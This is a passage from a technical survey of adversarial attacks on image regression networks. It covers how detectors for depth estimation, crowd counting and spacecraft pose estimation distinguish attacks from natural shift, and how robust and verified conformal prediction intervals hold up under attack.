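Reducing false alarms on clean images would not be enough either. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, the detector would raise 3,190 alarms, and 3% of them would come from attacks. Even with no false alarms on clean images, most alarms would come from attacks only if the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the shifted images.

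A second test could examine only the images that set off the alarm. If it flagged 90% of the attacked images and 5% of the others, about 470 images would remain, 18% of them attacks. A person might be able to inspect that many. The test would need to use a property that differs between attacks and natural shifts.

### Differences that might separate them

Most digital attacks change each pixel value by only a few levels, whereas snow or a new city changes the whole image. Without the clean image, the operator cannot measure the size of the perturbation directly, but can blur the image slightly and see how much the predicted depth changes. In experiments by Belousov and colleagues, blurring removed most of the error caused by PGD, so the predictions for attacked images must have changed a great deal. The error on clean images changed only a little.

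The model would probably also predict similar depths for a photograph of a snowy street before and after blurring, since the effect of snow does not depend on an exact pattern of tiny changes. The predictions might differ for a grainy night image, however, and an attacker who knew about the test could look for a perturbation that survives the blur. A printed patch would evade the test even more easily because it is large and visible.

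The spatial pattern of the uncertainty might also differ. Fog affects distant surfaces most, and a dirty lens affects the same pixels in every frame, while an attack on one car might raise the uncertainty only around that car. However, natural shifts can also produce local patterns, so a local rise may only reflect an unfamiliar object. In one of the real HOPE photographs, Depth Anything V2 misjudged the depth of the foreground object, and the learned confidence score marked the entire object as uncertain. The uncertainty estimates that Macdonald and colleagues tested also responded to both attacks and harmless unusual content.

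Another possible sign of an attack is an error far too large for the stated uncertainty. An attacker tries to increase the error but has no reason to increase the uncertainty. Measuring the error requires a second sensor, such as a laser scanner that returns the true distance for some pixels. If the model predicts 80 m with a standard deviation of 2 m and the scanner measures 20 m, the error is 30 standard deviations.

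Natural shift also makes models overconfident, though often less than attacks do. If errors follow a normal distribution and a 90% interval covers only 55% of the true values, the errors are typically about 2.2 times as large as the model predicts. A threshold of, for example, ten standard deviations might then separate extreme attacks from most natural shifts, but it would miss attacks that cause smaller errors and could fail where the model is extremely confident outside its training range. On ChairAngle-Tails, the average interval of the network with a variance output was only about 1° long on validation images, so an error of a few degrees would be several times the predicted uncertainty.

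Information from outside the image may be more useful than any of these signs. Unlike a perturbation of a single digital image, snow affects all the cameras on a street and lasts for hours, and a weather report can confirm it. An attacker could still wait for snow, when operators expect alarms and may ignore them.

### Tests that include both kinds of input

The depth studies by Amini et al., Nair et al. and Baumann et al. included both FGSM-attacked images and ApolloScape driving scenes, but none calculated the AUROC for distinguishing between them.

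*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* scored both corrupted and attacked images with one method, but only for classifiers and only to find wrong predictions within each group. A score can find wrong predictions well in both groups and still be useless for distinguishing corrupted images from attacked ones.

A suitable test for depth estimation would use attacked and naturally shifted images with similar depth errors. Otherwise, a detector might appear to detect attacks when it only responds to larger errors. The test should also include several kinds of natural shift, because a score that separates attacked images from foggy ones may not separate them from images taken with a new camera.

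### Where the boundary becomes unclear

Attack and natural shift differ partly in intention, which may not show in the image. PDE allows up to 60 settings for each type of scene change. Someone who tried all of them and chose the one with the largest depth error would be carrying out an attack, even if the result was an ordinary room with an unusual lamp. The same lamp could have been there by accident, and a detector given only the image could not tell the two cases apart.

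Some depth estimation studies further blur the boundary between natural shift and attack by classing attacks as unfamiliar data or calling them "noise". A detection rate for "perturbed" or "unfamiliar" images is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether they chose each change to an image for its effect on the model.

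## Other detectors and intervals with guarantees

Some defenses do not use the model's own uncertainty. One kind checks a second signal, such as another output of the network, that an attacker would also have to control. Another kind attaches an interval to each prediction instead of detecting attacks, and the interval stays valid under every perturbation within a stated limit.

### Crowd counting with a depth check

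Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*, built a detector for networks that count people in photographs. These networks predict a density map, whose values add up to the number of people in the image. The detector adds a depth map:

1. The training images come with the position of every head and with a depth map. Each head becomes a small blob in the true density map, with values that add up to one.
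2. An encoder turns the image into features. Two decoders read these features, and one predicts density while the other predicts depth. Training minimises the squared density error plus 0.01 times the squared depth error.
3. For a new image, the detector compares the predicted depth z at each pixel with a reference depth z_ref, using the relative error |z − z_ref| / z_ref.
4. It marks the pixel as attacked if this error exceeds 5% of the largest one in the training data.

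A perturbation that changes the predicted density also changes the shared features, so it will probably change the predicted depth too. The reference depth can come from a depth sensor, the known geometry of the scene or a separate depth network. The method works best with a fixed camera, where the true depth changes only as people come and go. Adding depth estimation did not make the counting less accurate, and on ShanghaiTechRGBD, a dataset of crowd photographs with sensor depths, it reduced the mean error from 4.8 to 4.3 people.

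Liu and colleagues tested FGSM with one step and with 19 steps, in untargeted and targeted versions, with a budget of 15/255. They altered only one quarter of each image and scored how well the marked pixels matched that quarter. The score is the number of pixels both marked and attacked, divided by the number marked, attacked or both. The table shows results for untargeted attacks on ShanghaiTechRGBD. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the depth check and tries to keep the predicted depth unchanged.

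| Detector | One step | 19 steps | One step, informed | 19 steps, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth check | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Variance output | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

If a detector marks as many pixels as the attacker altered, a score of 0.54 means about 70% of its marks are correct. A detector that marked every pixel would score 0.25, so dropout, the Bayesian method in this comparison, gave no useful information about where the attack was.

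Liu and colleagues state that they used the best threshold for each uncertainty method. But a threshold low enough to mark every pixel would have raised dropout's score to 0.25, so their search may have missed better thresholds, and the uncertainty methods could perform somewhat better than in the table. The depth check also had the highest score for every attack on two other datasets, one from an indoor surveillance camera and one from squares in Venice. When a separate depth network supplied the reference on ShanghaiTechRGBD, the check's score against attackers unaware of it fell only slightly, to between 0.48 and 0.51.

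These scores measure how well the detector locates an attack within an attacked image. They do not give the false-alarm rate on clean images, and the comparison includes no naturally shifted images.

To protect a depth network, the method would also need a different second task, such as segmentation, with its own reference. An operator who already had a reliable reference depth for every pixel would have little need for the network's prediction.

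### When the attacker controls both outputs

The informed attacker raises the density error minus λ times the depth error, so a larger λ keeps the depth closer to its original value. The table shows the effect of the untargeted 19-step attack on ShanghaiTechRGBD, whose images contain 66 people on average. The depth errors are in metres, converted from a scale on which 1 equals 20 m.

| Attack | Counting error | Depth error | Detection score |
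|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 people | 0.8 m | |
| Unaware of the check | 64.6 people | 2.8 m | 0.58 |
| Informed, λ = 0.01 | 63.8 people | 2.0 m | 0.45 |
| Informed, λ = 1 | 36.7 people | 1.6 m | 0.36 |
| Informed, λ = 100 | 14.8 people | 1.2 m | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers who know about the check cannot attack effectively and still avoid detection. Attackers who evade the check do lose most of the damage they could otherwise cause. But at λ = 100 the counting error is still more than three times the error on clean images, while the detection score is barely above the 0.25 obtained by marking everything. An error of 15 people could matter to someone who wants to understate the size of a demonstration.

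This attack probably also underestimates what is possible, because it penalises every change in depth and not only errors above the detector's threshold.

The attacker might also alter the reference depth. To guard against this with fixed cameras, Liu and colleagues record the smallest and largest depth at each pixel in the training data and mark any reference value outside this range. This caught over 90% of altered pixels even when the change was only 1% of the mean depth. But the attacker in that test added a fixed fraction of the mean depth and did not try to stay within the recorded range. At pixels where people often walk past, the range is wide enough to hide a false depth of several metres.

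Any second signal from the same network has the same weakness as an uncertainty score, since an attacker with white-box access can include it in the attack. A separate sensor is harder for an attacker to control, but it adds cost, and an attacker who can change the scene may be able to affect both sensors.

### Detecting attacks on spacecraft pose estimation

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) trained a detector for a spacecraft that uses a camera to approach a satellite. The pose network returns nine numbers, three for the satellite's relative position and six for its orientation. On clean rendered images, its mean errors are 0.49 m in position and 0.68° in orientation.

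The detector uses SHAP values, which divide each of these numbers among the features that contributed to it. The network's last shared layer has 1,000 features, so each image gives a table of 9 by 1,000 contributions. A recurrent network processes the nine rows in sequence and classifies the image as clean or adversarial. Wang and colleagues trained it on 15,000 clean images and 15,000 images attacked with FGSM, at five budgets from 0.01 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

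They then tested it on three simulated approaches of 2,500 frames each, using FGSM with the same five budgets. They report an average accuracy of 99.21% but do not explain why the fifteen accuracies they list average 99.52%. Accuracy was almost perfect at budgets of 0.05 and above, and between 96.9% and 99.0% at 0.01. The average was 96.29% on photographs of a scale model in a laboratory.

The attacks that were hardest to detect did little harm. With a budget of 0.01, even 20 attacked frames in a row did not make the simulated spacecraft miss its target position. With a budget of 0.05, 20 frames were enough to make it miss from most starting distances.

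But Wang and colleagues train and test the detector only on FGSM attacks. It may have learned to recognise traces of FGSM, and a PGD attack might leave different ones. They also do not test an attacker who tries to keep the SHAP values normal. The 99% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears, and is not comparable with the lower scores for crowd counting, where the detector had to locate the attacked pixels without training on attacks.

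### Testing groups of images

Some detectors examine several images together, because a small change that is invisible in one image may show up in the statistics of many. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to classifiers. It uses two statistics to compare the classifier's internal features for a window of incoming images with those for a reference set of clean images.

One statistic compares how widely the features of each group spread. For a set of images P, with f(x) for the features of image x and ℓ for a similarity between feature vectors, the spread is:

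V = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x))] − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))]

With the Gaussian similarity used in the experiments, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread of a set of images is 1 minus the average similarity between two random images in it. An average similarity of 0.8 for clean images and 0.6 for attacked images would give spreads of 0.2 and 0.4. The other statistic compares how the features respond to random noise added to each image, since attacked images may be less stable.

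To set the threshold, the detector pools both groups, splits them at random many times and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. If the original statistic is larger than 95% of these values, the detector raises an alarm. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean windows, regardless of the attack.

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against unseen attacks, including transfer attacks and an adaptive attack. The attacks they describe include FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. They varied the per-pixel budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and also tested budgets on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The test detected nearly every attack with a budget of 4/255 and a window of only ten images. An earlier test, which compared the average position of the features, detected 91% of attacks with 100 images but only 59% with 20.

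The windows contained at least 20% attacked images, so these results give little evidence of whether the test would detect an attacker who alters a single frame. Part of the reasoning relies on attacked images lying close to a classifier's decision boundaries, which regression models do not have. But a depth network has internal features, so someone could try the same test on it.

USAD cannot separate attacks from natural shift either. Zhou and colleagues state that the test checks whether two groups come from the same distribution, and that harmless shifts may trigger it too. This could happen all the time in a car, because ten consecutive frames show the same street under the same light and so would differ from a varied reference set even without an attack.

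### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any model into an interval for its next prediction. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for regression:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside another part, the calibration set.
2. For each calibration image, calculate an error score, such as s = |y − f(x)|, where y is the true value and f(x) the prediction.
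3. Sort the n scores and choose the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses allowed. Call it q.
4. For each new image, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.5 m and the model predicts 5 m, the interval runs from 4.5 to 5.5 m. The score of a new image from the same source is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the error is no larger than q with at least 90% probability. This holds for any model, but an inaccurate model gives wide intervals.

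For a depth map, the score has to summarise a whole image, because errors at neighbouring pixels are related and the pixels are therefore not independent examples. Using the largest error in the map would give an interval that covers every pixel at once in 90% of images, but it would probably be much longer than an interval for a single pixel.

### Adding a margin for attacks

An attacked image does not come from the same source as the calibration images, so the guarantee no longer applies. It can be restored if the perturbation has a known limit on its effect. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can change the error score of any image by more than 0.3 m. Then:

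score under attack ≤ clean score + 0.3 m

The clean score is at most 0.5 m for 90% of images, so the score under attack is at most 0.8 m for at least the same 90%. The robust interval therefore has a half-width of 0.8 m. If the true depth is 5.4 m and the clean prediction is 5 m, the error is 0.4 m. An attack that lowers the prediction to 4.7 m raises the error to 0.7 m, so the true depth falls outside the ordinary interval but inside the robust one.

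This interval has the same width for every image, clean or attacked, so it cannot reveal an attack, but it can still guide decisions. If a car needs 20 m to stop and the robust interval runs from 24 to 30 m, the car has enough room whether or not someone attacked the image. The guarantee holds only on average over images and only for pixel changes within the budget. A printed patch that changes pixels by more than the budget can cause an error of any size.

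The limit of 0.3 m has to be proved. An attack that moves the prediction by 0.2 m shows only that the limit is at least 0.2 m, because a better attack might move the prediction further.

### Conformal prediction and distributionally robust optimisation

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this argument. Distributionally robust optimisation optimises for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. Like conformal prediction, it uses calibration scores to set a threshold. Conformal prediction adds caution by taking a higher-ranked score, while the robust method adds a margin to the value of the score.

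Their result for shifted data assumes that shifted and original scores can be paired so that no pair differs by more than η. Adding η to either threshold restores the guarantee. The calculation above does this with a threshold of 0.5 m and η = 0.3 m. A second version also allows a fraction ρ of the scores to change by any amount, and uses a higher rank to compensate. With ρ = 0.05, a target of 90% requires a rank of at least 95%. This version could be appropriate for modeling an attacker who can place a large patch in a few images but must keep to a small budget in the rest.

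Long and colleagues also point out that the coverage guaranteed by ordinary conformal prediction is an average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and coverage with that set may fall below the target. In their test on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, only 55% of the calibration sets gave ordinary conformal prediction at least 90% coverage. Their corrected versions aim to raise that share to at least 90%.

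The nuScenes experiment predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds, assuming constant speed and direction. The score is the distance between the predicted and true positions, so the interval becomes a circle around the prediction. To create a shift, the experiment uses vehicles driving straight for calibration and vehicles that turn for testing.

| Method | Assumed shift | Coverage | Radius |
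|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | None | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Conformal prediction with margin | η = 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| Robust optimisation with margin | η = 8 m | 92.3% | 31.5 m |
| Conformal prediction with margin and higher rank | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |
| Robust optimisation with margin and higher rank | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 94.1% | 33.1 m |

The added margins restored coverage, but the guarantee does not explain the results for η = 8 m. The 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 m for straight driving to 29.7 m for turning, and this 9.5 m increase was larger than the 8 m shift the method assumed. Coverage still exceeded 90% because the correction for unlucky calibration sets added almost 3 m to the radius.

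This shows how hard it is to choose η. Long and colleagues say that every version needs the size of the shift as an input, and that estimating it from data remains an open problem. A perturbation budget is easier to state in advance than a change in traffic, but someone still has to convert it from brightness levels into metres of error. The nuScenes experiment does not test that conversion because it uses recorded trajectories, without images or attacks.

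### Verified intervals for regression

Neural network verification can provide the missing limit. A verifier starts with the range of values each input can take within the budget and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer, ending with a range that must contain the output. Exact methods find the smallest such range but are slow, while faster methods return a valid range that may be much too wide.

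Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, combined verification with conformal prediction, and describe theirs as the first robust conformal method to support regression. Their network predicts the lower and upper ends of an interval, and the conformal step adds a correction q at both ends. For an image x that someone may have attacked, the robust interval is:

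[ lowest possible lower end − q, highest possible upper end + q ]

The verifier searches all images within the budget of x, including the clean image, so the robust interval always contains the interval the clean image would have had. Suppose the network returns 4.6 to 5.4 m for the received image and q is 0.1 m. The ordinary interval is then 4.5 to 5.5 m. If the network's lower end could be as low as 4.3 m and its upper end as high as 5.7 m within the budget, the robust interval is 4.2 to 5.8 m.

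A second version runs the verifier only on the calibration images and uses each image's worst possible score. New images then need no verification, but the operator must repeat the calibration whenever the budget changes.

Jeary and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. The network takes the starting positions and predicts the total reward over five steps. They used FGSM as the attack and set the target coverage at 90%. The table shows the results at the largest budget, ε = 0.04.

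| Task | Ordinary: coverage, length | Verified for each input: coverage, length | Verified in calibration: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5%, 0.49 | 98.5%, 0.86 | 96.6%, 0.81 |
| Spread | 76.8%, 0.61 | 99.1%, 0.99 | 97.7%, 1.05 |
| Push | 84.1%, 0.65 | 96.1%, 0.80 | 92.4%, 0.80 |

The robust intervals were between 22% and 74% longer than the ordinary ones. The experiments tested only FGSM, but this matters less than it would for a detector, because the proof covers every attack within the budget. The inputs were positions rather than images, so the results do not show how long the intervals would be for an image regression model.

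Jeary and colleagues did use images in their classification experiments, but allowed only very small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean length of the perturbation was at most 0.03, which is about a seventh of a brightness level per value if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly. Ordinary conformal prediction still covered 87.8% of the attacked images, so the robust method had little coverage to restore. Yet it increased the average number of classes in the prediction set from 1.7 to at least 4.5.

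Verification took about half a second per image for this network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one trained on CIFAR-100. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification becomes infeasible for large networks and that faster methods give ranges too wide to be useful. A depth model with a large pretrained backbone would be far larger than the networks they tested.

### How wide the intervals become

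Earlier robust methods for classifiers average the score over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how fast the score can change as the image changes. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction*, from 2023, notes that this smoothing tends to produce large prediction sets. In tests by Jeary and colleagues, a corrected version of the smoothing method returned every class for every image on all three datasets, so the sets always contained the right answer but gave the operator no information.

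One response is to guarantee coverage for most perturbations instead of all. That may be enough for random noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that the guarantee doesn't include.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead considers keeping the ordinary prediction set and using extra held-out data to calculate how far coverage could rise or fall under attack. An operator might learn, for example, that intervals with 90% coverage on clean images keep at least 70% under attacks within a given budget. This avoids the longer intervals on clean images that the paper names as a drawback of robust sets, but it gives weaker protection.

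For depth estimation, a better verifier can shorten the intervals only up to a point. Belousov and colleagues' PGD attack, with a budget of 3/255, raised a depth model's RMSE on indoor images to 6.41 m. Any interval valid at this budget has to allow for those errors, because the attack produces them. Even if no error exceeded 10 m, a fixed-width interval would need a half-width of about 5.9 m to cover 90% of the attacked pixels, which is wide enough to include every possible distance in most rooms.

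A useful interval therefore requires a depth network that is harder to attack. Jeary and colleagues expect adversarial training to help, since it also gives the verifier tighter ranges, but they did not use it in their experiments.
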